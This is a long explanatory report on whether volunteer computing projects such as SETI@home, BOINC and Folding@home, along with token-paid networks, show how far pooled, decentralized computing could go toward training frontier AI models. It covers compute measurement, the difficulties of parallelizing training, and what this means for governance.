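# Volunteer and Token-Paid Computing Networks as Precedents for Pooled AI Compute

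## Pooled computing and the question it raises for AI

Volunteer computing means running a large calculation, usually for science, on machines whose owners donate spare computing time. A token-paid network instead pays whoever supplies the computing, using a tradable digital token. Since about the beginning of 2024, several start-ups have tried to train AI models on pools of this kind, whose machines are in many places, have many owners, and are connected only by the internet. Their models are still small compared with those of the leading companies. Could scattered machines, donated or paid for in tokens, ever provide enough computing to train a leading AI model?

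People who think pooled computing could work for AI tend to point to four precedents. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley launched in 1999, sent radio telescope recordings to home computers, which searched them for signals from other civilisations. BOINC, a software platform from the same laboratory, lets any research group set up a similar project. Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, simulates how proteins move, and in 2020 it became the first computing pool to pass a billion billion operations per second. Bitcoin, a digital currency that started in 2009, rewards people whose computers guess at solutions to a cryptographic puzzle. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as reference points for how large a pooled training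 network might become. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also cite Folding@home in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but they warn against applying its speed directly to AI because the two kinds of work are so different.

### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers stored in the computer format called floating point. The number of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Writers often use "FLOPS" for both. A machine that runs at one exaflop, or 10^18 FLOP/s, for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

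Comparing the speed of a protein-simulation network with that of an AI data centre requires knowing the numerical precision behind each figure, which is the number of binary digits (bits) used for each number. Scientific simulations mostly use 32 or 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and developers now do a great deal of training in 16 or 8 bits, which is faster. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, can do 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, about half that at 16 bits, and only about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An exaflop therefore takes about 500 of these chips at 8 bits and about 15,000 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

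Speed figures also differ in who measured them and when. Rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip with all its circuits busy. Even this can be an overstatement. Nvidia's headline number for the H100 at 8 bits is twice the one above because it assumes a neural network with many zeros that the chip can skip, so Epoch AI halves it before counting. For a computing network, peak speed is the highest total the network ever reached. For a data centre, it usually means the sum of the chips' rated speeds, whether or not anyone has run them all at full speed. Sustained speed is what the machines keep up over the weeks of a real job, and it is the figure that matters for training a model. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful work, which Epoch AI assumes is 30% for a large modern AI site.

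### Independent work and coupled work

Computer scientists call a job embarrassingly parallel when it splits into pieces that need no communication with one another. Marking a national multiple-choice exam is an example. A thousand teachers can each mark a bundle of papers at home, whenever they like, and post back the scores without ever speaking to each other. If one falls ill, the organisers send that bundle to somebody else.

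A job is tightly coupled when the workers must exchange results often, so that each waits for the others. A committee drafting a contract works this way if every clause builds on the one before. The members can all propose wording at once, but nobody can start on clause nine until everyone has the agreed text of clause eight. If one member answers letters once a week, the whole committee moves at that pace, and adding members makes the waiting worse.

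The work in all four precedents is embarrassingly parallel, or close to it, meaning that it splits into pieces that need little or no communication between machines. A SETI@home computer could search its stretch of recording without results from any other computer. A Folding@home computer runs its own piece of a simulation and sends the result back to a server. In Bitcoin, one machine's failed guess is of no use to any other. The size of these networks is therefore good evidence of how many machines people will lend or buy under the right conditions, but it doesn't show whether the same machines could work together on a single job over home internet connections.

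### How training proceeds

A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts them step by step. The machines run a batch of data through the network and measure how far the outputs miss the target. From that they compute the gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every parameter, and apply it. Every machine must have the updated parameters before it starts the next batch because the next gradient depends on them, so the updates have to be computed in order, however much hardware is available. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, went through roughly 235,000 updates by Epoch AI's estimate, each from a batch of about 63 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

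Part of training can run in parallel. In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each machine holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch without communicating with the others. The machines must then combine their gradients, and each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second over cables that connect them directly. Home connections are far slower, and the slowest one delays all the machines. A large model may not fit in a home computer's memory, in which case the machines must also exchange intermediate results within each step.

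Researchers disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI later reached a more hopeful conclusion about the engineering because of progress in low-communication training, a family of methods that let machines work through many batches before exchanging data, or that shrink the messages they send. Kryś and colleagues estimate that these methods can reduce how often copies of the model must synchronise by up to a factor of 500. The methods somewhat reduce the model's quality, and developers have not yet combined most of them at large scale. If they do work at that scale, the supply of machines becomes the limiting factor, and the older networks provide the most evidence about that supply.

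Reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the main training run, also needs less coordination between machines than the rest of modern training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update shifts the model's parameters towards whatever the better attempts had in common. Every machine still has to receive the updates, but producing the attempts takes a large part of the time, and machines can do that independently, even with a copy of the model that is two to five steps out of date.

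### How large training runs and data centres are now

Companies seldom publish the size of their training runs, so the figures for 2026 are estimates. The highest recent estimate from a news organisation is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The New York Times put its training at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). This figure is second-hand, but it fits other public information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model was the company's first to train on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Chips of that generation are rated at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so 100,000 of them at 30% utilisation would take about eleven weeks to do 10^27 FLOP, which is a believable length for such a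 run. Epoch AI's summary of its databases still lists Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, as the record, at about 5 × 10^26. A round 10^27 FLOP seems a fair yardstick, probably accurate to within a factor of about two.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Its rated speed is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 3,000 exaflops. At 30% utilisation, the site would sustain 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s and could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about thirteen days if every chip worked on it. Epoch AI cautions, however, that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers against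 946 for Colossus 2. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

A pool would not have to match Colossus 2 to train a leading model. To complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a typical length for a large run, it would need to sustain about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is what 195,000 H100 chips deliver at 30% utilisation. This is nearly fifty times the highest speed Folding@home ever recorded, before allowing for numerical precision or the time machines would lose waiting for each other.

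The computing needed to match the leading models also keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, a pool that took two years to reach today's level would then need about 25 times as much to match the leaders. Data centres have kept pace. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the biggest site in December 2025, could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Colossus 2 has about four times the capacity that Fairwater Atlanta had then. The largest sites may stop growing for a while, since Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

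### Why the concentration of computing matters to regulators

Governments that want to oversee the most capable AI systems need something they can find and inspect, and computing hardware is an obvious candidate. Large training runs have needed many expensive chips, housed in one building or a few, and as much electricity as a city. Kryś and colleagues call such sites an attractive lever for governance because they are easy to detect and have few owners. Several laws and proposals depend on this. Some laws attach duties to training runs above a set number of FLOP, which requires that someone can count the FLOP. Some proposals would have cloud companies check who rents their chips. Plans for halting a dangerous run in an emergency require an operator whom officials can contact. Epoch AI notes that many such schemes work only while training over the internet stays far behind the frontier.

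The sites are visible, but imperfectly. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of most of them from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and a government could presumably do better. Its database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing as of December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's staff look for the biggest sites first, so the missing computing is probably mostly at smaller sites, where a pool would find its members.

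Policy discussions often conflate distributed and decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues call training distributed when a single company spreads one run over several of its own data centres because no one site can supply enough power. They call it decentralised when many unrelated owners contribute machines to a common run with no central body in charge. Both can use the same low-communication methods. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that fears about the policy effects of spreading training out are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. Officials could track those companies' chip purchases, and the fibre-optic cables between the sites would require large, conspicuous construction projects.

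That answer is convincing for companies with several data centres. It is less convincing for a pool of strangers, where no member needs to own much and machines connect over the ordinary internet instead of new cable. Such a pool might also have no off switch, because the machines in a true peer-to-peer network coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network worked this way by 2025, although some developers aim for it. They also see possible benefits, including a check on the power of the largest AI companies and the chance to train on private data without handing it to anyone.

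A pool's prospects depend heavily on how much computing the big companies don't hold. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world total was equivalent to about 20.2 million H100 chips, so the remaining 29% is nearly six million, or thirty times what the 100-day run above would need. Most of that belongs to other cloud firms, AI developers, Chinese companies and governments, which bought it for their own purposes and have no evident reason to lend it to a pool. The total excludes the processors and graphics cards in people's homes, where volunteer projects have found most of their machines.

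## The record of SETI@home and BOINC, 1999 to 2026

SETI@home sent out its first work units in May 1999 and its last in March 2020. BOINC, the platform that grew out of it, still serves 26 projects. Together they provide 27 years of evidence about how much computing people will lend without pay.

### One work unit from telescope to result

Most of the recordings came from the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, a radio telescope with a dish 305 metres across. SETI@home did not control where the telescope pointed. Its recorder ran alongside other astronomers' observations and kept a 2.5 MHz band centred near the frequency at which hydrogen gas emits. In later years, staff shipped the recordings to Berkeley on disk drives.

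*SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program divided the band into 256 narrower ones, each about 9.8 kHz wide, and cut each of these into 107-second stretches. Each stretch was one work unit. A fixed point in the sky took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, and successive stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds so that at least one work unit contained the whole crossing and no host needed data from another.

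Each work unit held 2^20 (about a million) samples. At two bits per sample, that came to 262,144 bytes, or about 350,000 once encoded as text for transmission. When home connections improved, the project switched to four bits per sample to preserve more of the signal, which would make a work unit about 700,000 bytes in the same encoding.

The host then searched the data for signals that nature isn't known to produce. The main difficulty was that a transmitter on a rotating planet keeps changing its speed relative to the Earth, so its frequency drifts, as a siren's pitch does when an ambulance passes. The drift rate isn't known in advance, so the program tried up to 123,000 rates. For each one, it undid the drift, used Fourier transforms to split the signal into its component frequencies, and looked for steady tones, pulses and repeated patterns.

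Each work unit needed an estimated 3 × 10^13 FLOP in the later years of the project. A Fourier transform of L samples needs about 5L log₂ L operations. Adding up the transforms for every drift rate, with the longest ones (131,072 samples) run most often, gives about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and Korpela and colleagues report that transforms were about half of the computation. Timings roughly support this estimate. The median work unit took 7,746 seconds of processor time on Windows machines that weren't using a graphics card. At 3 billion operations per second, a typical benchmark speed for one processor core in 2018, that comes to about 2 × 10^13 FLOP.

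The host sent back only a short list of detections, moments when the signal was unusually strong or regular. A companion paper, also called *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), reports that the project collected about 12 billion detections. Software at the centre removed interference and grouped the rest into some 20 million candidates. People had time to inspect only about 1,000 of these, and they chose roughly 200 to observe again with FAST, a larger telescope in China. Nobody has yet found a repeatable signal from another civilisation.

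Communication limited the project even though its work was well suited to scattered machines. The project began with three desktop computers as servers. Volunteers' requests quickly overwhelmed them, and the number of servers eventually grew to about 20. Outgoing work units filled the laboratory's 100-megabit connection, so the team had to rent one ten times faster. SETI@home searched only 2.5 MHz of the spectrum, partly because every recording had to pass through home internet connections. SERENDIP VI, a search at the same telescope with dedicated hardware, covered 280 MHz, although with much less sensitivity.

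### How BOINC generalised the method

The original SETI@home program combined the signal analysis with everything needed to fetch work and return results, so volunteers had to install a new copy whenever the analysis changed. David Anderson, who directed SETI@home, began developing BOINC in 2002 to fetch work and return results for any project. A volunteer installs BOINC once and chooses which projects to support, and BOINC downloads and updates their programs. The first BOINC project opened in 2004, and SETI@home moved to the platform in 2005.

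*BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes a system in which a host whose queue is running low contacts a project's server and reports its hardware and how often it is available. The server then picks work units that the host can probably finish by their deadlines. If a deadline passes without a result, the server treats the host as gone and sends a copy of the work unit to another. A deadline of a few weeks is fine for work that isn't urgent. Even a single server can hand out hundreds of work units a second.

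BOINC tolerates churn because, when a host disappears, the project loses only one work unit's worth of computing and some time, and every other host carries on. Neural network training tolerates such losses much less well because each update depends on earlier ones.

BOINC also awards credit, a score based on the estimated FLOP a host has done. Public tables rank volunteers and teams by credit, and Korpela and colleagues report that the competition led some people to buy powerful computers with several graphics cards just to run SETI@home.

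The variety of hardware created a lot of work for developers. By 2018 SETI@home had 86 versions of its programs, covering nine combinations of processor and operating system as well as many types of graphics card. Volunteers wrote some of the fastest versions, and the project later adopted many of them.

### The cost of checking results

Some results come back wrong because chips overheat, programs have bugs, and a few volunteers have faked results to collect credit. BOINC's basic defence is replication, in which the server sends the same work unit to two unrelated hosts and compares their answers. If the answers disagree, the server sends the work unit to a third host, and so on until enough answers match.

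The comparison has to allow for small differences because processors don't all round numbers the same way. SETI@home accepted two results if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 Hz and their signal strengths within 1%. Simulations of physical systems are harder to check, since a tiny rounding difference can grow until two correct runs give very different results. For these, BOINC can send both copies to hosts with matching hardware and software, which should produce identical answers. Training a neural network can also amplify rounding differences, so a training pool that checked its nodes by replication would probably need something similar.

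Doing everything twice halves the pool's useful capacity. BOINC later reduced this loss with adaptive replication. The server counts each host's consecutive correct results, and once the count passes a threshold, it checks that host only occasionally, at random. A single failure made a SETI@home host untrusted again until it had returned a number of valid results. Korpela and colleagues put the loss under this system at a few percent.

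That figure comes from a pool where cheaters could gain only points. A network that pays for results gives people more reason to build a good reputation and then exploit it, so it would probably have to check their work more often.

### Hosts and speed

Published totals can make volunteer projects look much larger than they were at any one time. Charlene Anderson's *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (2006) credits SETI@home with nearly six million participants, but that counts everyone who had ever joined. The number of active participants peaked at about one million, within roughly a year of the launch. The gap is even wider at World Community Grid, a BOINC project that hosts research in many fields. Its statistics page, *By project*, listed 7.7 million devices in February 2026, almost 60 times the number of hosts active across all of BOINC that August.

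The table below therefore uses only active hosts. The 2010 figure comes from Guinness World Records, and the 2026 figure is BOINC's own daily average on 13 August. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaflop, and a gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s. The last column shows the average speed divided by the number of hosts.

| Date | Pool | Active hosts | Average speed (petaFLOP/s) | Speed per host (gigaFLOP/s) | Source |
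|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | SETI@home | 350,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Korpela and colleagues |
| August 2010 | BOINC, all projects | 527,880 | 5.4 | 10 | Guinness World Records |
| 2018 | All volunteer computing | about 700,000 | 93 | 133 | Anderson |
| 2020 | SETI@home | 140,000 | 0.6 | 4 | Korpela and colleagues |
| August 2026 | BOINC, all projects | 130,853 | 15.2 | 116 | BOINC statistics |

SETI@home lost 60% of its hosts between 2006 and 2020, yet its speed rose sixfold because the average host became about 15 times faster. Graphics cards, which the project began using in about 2010, accounted for much of the gain and eventually did 86% of the computing on Windows machines. The most widely used version of its software for Nvidia cards finished a typical work unit in about nine minutes, compared with more than two hours on an ordinary processor.

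Across BOINC, too, the number of hosts fell by three quarters from 2010 to 2026, while the average host became 11 times faster. Total speed therefore rose to 2.8 times its 2010 level, or about 7% a year, compared with fivefold a year for the computing used for frontier language models.

The speeds are much less certain than the host counts. BOINC derives them from credit, and the code for its statistics page divides a day's credit by 200 million to get petaFLOP/s. Published speeds for SETI@home alone vary widely. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) gives an average of 3.5 petaFLOP/s, several times either figure in the table, while in 2018 Anderson put it at about 1 petaFLOP/s.

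SETI@home's lifetime total is also uncertain. Korpela and colleagues estimate about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but a crude check based on detections gives a lower figure. Between 2006 and 2020 the project recorded about 5 billion spikes, the most common type of detection. A work unit produced about seven spikes on average, which implies roughly 700 million work units. At 3 × 10^13 FLOP each, and with every one done twice, they would need only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The check leaves out the years before 2006, but the gap is large enough to treat the credit-based speeds as rough, and possibly too high by several times.

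The 2018 speed of 93 petaFLOP/s looks especially doubtful as a figure for BOINC. It covers all volunteer computing, which may explain part of the excess. Anderson estimates that SETI@home and two other large projects averaged about 1 petaFLOP/s each, and only about 30 projects existed, so BOINC seems unlikely to have supplied most of the total.

### Why participation fell

SETI@home received worldwide media coverage for about a year after its launch, and its founders attribute the early, gradual decline in volunteers to the end of that coverage. According to Anderson, volunteer computing had about a million participants at the beginning and about 200,000 by 2018. BOINC's statistics for August 2026 show 25,314.

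Anderson also blames the way BOINC was set up. He had expected new projects to keep appearing and to attract new volunteers, but the list of projects hardly changed. Starting a project was risky because a research group had to invest in it before knowing whether anyone would join. Every project had its own name and publicity, which confused the public, and volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own versions of BOINC, but none brought a significant lasting increase in volunteers.

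The SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* gives two reasons for the closure of SETI@home, the best-known project, and neither is a shortage of volunteers. The team had analysed all the data they needed for the time being, and managing the volunteers' computing took effort that they wanted to spend on the results. The closure can explain only part of BOINC's decline between 2010 and 2026. Even if all 140,000 of SETI@home's hosts had left for good, they would account for about a third of it, and some presumably moved to other projects.

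The move from desktop computers to laptops and phones probably hurt as well, though the evidence is indirect. Android devices did 0.4% of SETI@home's computing. BOINC doesn't run on iPhones because Apple forbids apps from downloading and running new programs, and Google's official app store has a similar restriction. A September 2025 thread on BOINC's developer mailing list discussed Google's plan to block unverified Android apps from 2026, which threatened the remaining ways of installing BOINC on Android. On phones that can run BOINC, it waits by default until the phone is plugged in and charged. Laptops can run BOINC normally, but Anderson notes that it can make a computer's fans speed up, which annoys some users. This seems more likely to matter on a laptop than on a desktop in a spare room.

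The cost of electricity is another plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. Volunteers pay for their own power, and a computer that draws an extra 100 watts around the clock uses 876 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to notice on a household bill. This arrangement also makes volunteer computing cheap for scientists. Anderson estimated that a project running at 1 petaFLOP/s cost its research group about $100,000 a year, while renting the same speed from Amazon would have cost $42 million.

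The remaining volunteers seem to be mostly enthusiasts. In 2026 the average active volunteer had about five computers on BOINC, up from three or four in 2018. Few of those computers are available to any one project that depends on graphics cards, the part of a home computer most useful for AI. *View breakdown by BOINC version* shows that GPUGRID, a molecular biology project that runs only on Nvidia cards, had 1,754 active computers in 2026.

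### Anderson's exascale estimate

*The People's Supercomputer* (2000), published a year after SETI@home's launch, describes Anderson as working towards a network of 100 million members. In 2018 he estimated volunteer computing's near-term potential at hundreds of exaflops. He set no date for reaching that capacity, but he explained his reasoning in enough detail to compare it with what happened.

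He began with more than 2 billion desktop and laptop computers. Current models had a peak speed of over 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so 2 billion of them could in principle reach about 6,000 exaflops. Studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that their computers are available about 60% of the time. Applying both percentages gives 180 to 360 exaflops, before counting phones.

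BOINC averaged 0.015 exaflops in August 2026, 12,000 to 24,000 times less than the estimate. Most of the shortfall came from too few people taking part. Anderson's percentages imply between 100 and 200 million hosts, but BOINC had 131,000, roughly 760 to 1,500 times fewer. Each participating host also delivered, on average, about 15 times less computing than the estimate implied.

The participation rate was the weakest step. It applied to people who had learned about volunteer computing, so using it for every computer in the world assumes that all their owners will hear about it, but Anderson wrote in the same paper that there had been little media coverage since 2001. A rate measured among people who had just learned about the idea is also weak evidence of how many will still be running the program five years later.

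The shortfall in speed per host is easier to explain. Anderson assumed the peak speed of current models, but volunteers' machines include older ones, and scientific programs use only part of a chip's rated speed, especially on graphics cards. Many BOINC projects have no graphics-card version at all. An AI pool could do better, since neural networks suit graphics cards well. But even at the speed per host Anderson assumed, BOINC's present hosts would supply only about a quarter of an exaflop.

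### Volunteers as a guide to paid pools

The two networks show that a scattered pool can last. BOINC still has more than 100,000 active hosts 22 years after its first project opened, despite constant churn and very small budgets. But such a pool is tiny by the current standards of AI training. Completing a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take about 8,000 times BOINC's average speed in August 2026, before allowing for communication. If the official total is right, SETI@home did about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 21 years. Colossus 2 could match that in about eleven minutes at 30% utilisation, although in much less precise arithmetic.

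A pool with stronger incentives might exceed these figures. BOINC mostly drew on computers people had bought for other reasons, and it offered their owners only a place in the rankings and a part in research they cared about. Even these rewards persuaded some volunteers to buy extra hardware. Anderson suggested in 2018 that digital tokens might attract more people, and at least one token, Gridcoin, already rewarded BOINC work. But BOINC itself has never paid its volunteers, so its record doesn't show how many more machines a substantial payment would attract.

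## Folding@home's growth in 2020 and what its exaflop measured

Folding@home's record includes a sudden surge, whereas BOINC's shows what volunteers supply when little changes from year to year. In February 2020 Folding@home had about 30,000 volunteers, after years of slow decline, and within three months it had grown to more than a million devices. Its software and the computers in people's homes stayed much the same over those months, but in February the project began simulating the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, which gave people a strong new reason to take part. The surge is therefore close to a natural experiment on volunteers' motives, though not a clean one, because lockdowns also kept many people at home beside idle computers.

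The surge also produced the best-known figure in volunteer computing, a speed of more than one exaflop. Epoch AI uses this figure as a reference point for pooled AI training, so how the project counted it matters.

### Dividing a calculation that runs in sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape and keeps flexing afterwards. To simulate one, a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeats. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, used steps of 4 femtoseconds (4 × 10^-15 seconds) when preparing their simulations. At that step size, simulating a millisecond of a protein's motion takes 250 billion steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. When Folding@home started, a processor could simulate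 about one nanosecond a day, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), a paper by the project's team, so simulating ten microseconds would have taken about 27 years.

This resembles neural network training, which is also a long chain of small updates. Vijay Pande's group at Stanford got around the problem by running many short simulations instead of one long one. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, explain that the method began with small proteins that have two states, unfolded and folded, separated by an energy barrier. Such a protein spends nearly all its time on one side of the barrier. Crossings are quick and have about the same small chance of happening at every moment, so a thousand one-nanosecond runs are about as likely to capture one as a single one-microsecond run.

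If a protein folds at a rate k, the chance that a run of length t includes a folding is 1 − e^(−kt), or about kt when the run is short. M separate runs should therefore produce about Mkt foldings. For a protein that takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, 10,000 runs of 10 nanoseconds would produce about ten. Researchers can estimate k from the number of foldings, and the machines don't need to communicate with each other. In its first year or so, the project gathered 10,000 years of processor time from more than 40,000 participants.

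The method works less well when a protein has to cross two barriers in turn, because a short run may only have time to cross one. Michael Shirts and Pande analysed this case in 2001. If F(t) is the chance that a single run has reached the final state by time t, the average wait until the first of M runs gets there is the integral of [1 − F(t)]^M over all times. If the protein crosses the second barrier 20 times as fast as the first, this formula gives a speed-up of only about 33 from 100 runs. Shirts and Pande also showed that the full hundredfold speed-up returns if the runs communicate, so that whenever one crosses a barrier, all the others jump to the far side.

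### Markov state models

Even simple proteins turned out to have several intermediate states, so from 2004 Pande's group developed a more general method, the Markov state model. It describes the shapes a protein can take and the probability of moving from each shape to every other within a fixed time.

To build a Markov state model, researchers run many short simulations from different starting shapes and group the resulting snapshots into states by similarity. They then choose an interval, called the lag time, and count how often a run in state i is in state j one lag time later. Dividing each count by the total for state i gives a probability, and these probabilities form a table called the transition matrix. Multiplying the matrix by itself predicts what happens over longer periods. The share of time the protein spends in each state is the set of proportions that the matrix leaves unchanged.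 Each slow process has a timescale of −τ / ln λ, where τ is the lag time and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix.

If one computer simulates a protein changing from shape A to shape B, and another starts at B and simulates the change to C, the model can estimate how long it takes to get from A to C, although no computer has simulated the whole trip. Voelz and colleagues did this for NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. They sorted its shapes into 100,000 small states, merged these into 2,000 larger ones, and used a lag time of 12 nanoseconds. In the model, the slowest process took about a millisecond, close to the folding time in experiments, even though the protein folded from start to finish in only a few of the runs.

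All this assumes that the protein's next state depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. If the states are too broad or the lag time is too short, this assumption fails and the predicted speeds can be badly wrong.

Researchers can also use a partly finished model to decide where to simulate next. Zimmerman and colleagues did this for the coronavirus's spike, the protein it uses to enter cells. In each round they ran 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds, rebuilt the model, and restarted from the shapes that looked most likely to lead to new ones. They ran the 22 rounds on Microsoft's cloud, then sent a varied selection of the shapes to volunteers, whose machines added more than a millisecond of simulation. This division of work seems sensible because every round has to wait for its slowest run, and a home computer can take days to return a work unit.

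Neural network training seems hard to divide in the same way, because a run can't start at its 100,000th update. The parameters at that point depend on all the earlier updates, even in low-communication training. A protein simulation, by contrast, can start from any plausible shape, including one halfway through folding.

### Anton and the single long trajectory

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, took the opposite approach and built a series of supercomputers called Anton, with custom chips and connections designed to run one simulation as fast as possible. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science for ab initio protein structure prediction* puts Anton's advantage over conventional computers at tenfold or more. According to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*, one Anton run simulated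 100 microseconds of a small protein segment folding from a fully stretched chain, and another simulated one millisecond of a folded protein's motion.

A single long run shows events in their true order, and researchers don't have to define states in advance. That makes it a good test of other methods, and *A Simulation-Free Topological Basis for Building Compact Koopman Models of Protein Folding*, a 2026 paper, still uses Anton's folding runs as a prominent example. But a process that takes a millisecond will happen only about once in a millisecond-long run, which is weak evidence about how often it happens. Many short runs give better statistics and suit studies that compare dozens of proteins or thousands of possible drugs.

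Voelz and colleagues report that the spike simulations on Microsoft's cloud captured very large movements, while conventional simulations of similar total length, on supercomputers or Anton 2, showed only small fluctuations. They put the cost of the cloud runs at about $70,000, against well over $3 million for getting the same result conventionally. The comparison comes from Folding@home's leaders and mainly supports their way of choosing starting points. It is weaker evidence for volunteer computing, since volunteers' machines did not do that part of the work.

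### The surge

IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19* reports that the number of volunteers rose from 30,000 in February to 400,000 in March, and that another 300,000 joined after that. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that more than 400,000 new devices arrived within two weeks of the first coronavirus announcement. According to IPS News, the biggest boost came on 13 March, when the chip maker Nvidia asked owners of its graphics cards to join. Greg Bowman, the project's director, said that this helped a lot. SETI@home's closure at the end of March also freed some experienced volunteers, but it can't explain much of the growth, since its 140,000 hosts would make up less than a seventh of a million devices even if all of them had moved.

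Sources disagree about the network's final size. Zimmerman and colleagues give more than a million devices, which probably includes many that had already left, because their growth chart shows cumulative users. NSF's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* gives 4.5 million people. That is far above every other count but close to the number of processor cores in the network, so the two may have been confused. A million devices is the safer figure. Even during one of the most heavily publicised emergencies in living memory, that would be only about 0.05% of the 2 billion desktops and laptops that Anderson started from in his 2018 estimate.

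Folding@home's *Project Timeline* records that the network passed 470 petaFLOP/s and then reached about 1.5 exaflops on 25 March. These figures are not directly comparable, because the project counts operations in two ways, "native" and "x86". The first is a native count announced on 20 March, when the x86 count was 958 petaFLOP/s, and the second is an x86 count. By either method, the network grew by a little over 60% in those five days rather than tripling. It reached 2.43 exaflops (x86) on 12 April.

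### What the exaflop counted

The difference between the counts comes from functions such as square roots and exponentials. A graphics card can do an exponential as a single operation, whereas an x86 processor, the type in most personal computers, needs a series of additions and multiplications. Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a guide for volunteers, explains that an exponential on a graphics card counts as one operation in the native count and 20 in the x86 count, while a square root counts as one and 15 respectively. Additions and multiplications count as one in both, and they make up most of the work, so the x86 total is only about twice the native one. The project at first published only the native count, to be cautious. It later added the x86 count to make comparisons with other computers fairer, according to a Folding@home blog post also titled *FLOPS*.

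The native count is the better guide for AI because neural network training consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The other count credits a graphics card with extra operations for exponentials because they would be slow on another chip, but that credit does not reflect any extra training.

*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's table for 25 March. It lists 435,563 graphics cards and 4.63 million processor cores, with a combined speed of 0.77 exaflops native and 1.55 exaflops x86. Nearly all of that came from the graphics cards. The table's 230,198 Mac cores had no accompanying graphics cards and contributed 2.6 petaFLOP/s, or about 11 gigaFLOP/s each. At the same rate, all 4.63 million cores would supply about 0.05 exaflops, or 7% of the native total and 3% of the x86 one.

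The table counts every device that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days. That window is reasonable for a stable network, but in March 2020 it covered almost the whole surge, so a device whose owner tried the program once and removed it the next day still counted in full. Zimmerman and colleagues later used a three-day window for their published estimate. They found about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million cores at the peak, with a combined speed of 1.01 exaflops.

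That figure also uses the x86 count. The paper's methods section assumes native speeds of 1.672 teraFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) for each graphics card and 0.0127 teraFLOP/s for each CPU core. Multiplying these by the number of cards and cores gives about 0.53 exaflops, so by the native count the active network never reached an exaflop.

| Date | Devices counted if active within | Native speed (exaflops) | x86 speed (exaflops) | Source |
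|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2020 | 50 days | 0.47 | 0.96 | Project announcement |
| 25 March 2020 | 50 days | 0.77 | 1.55 | Shilov |
| 12 April 2020 | 50 days | about 1.2 (calculated) | 2.43 | Project statistics |
| Peak in 2020 | 3 days | about 0.53 (calculated) | 1.01 | Zimmerman and colleagues |

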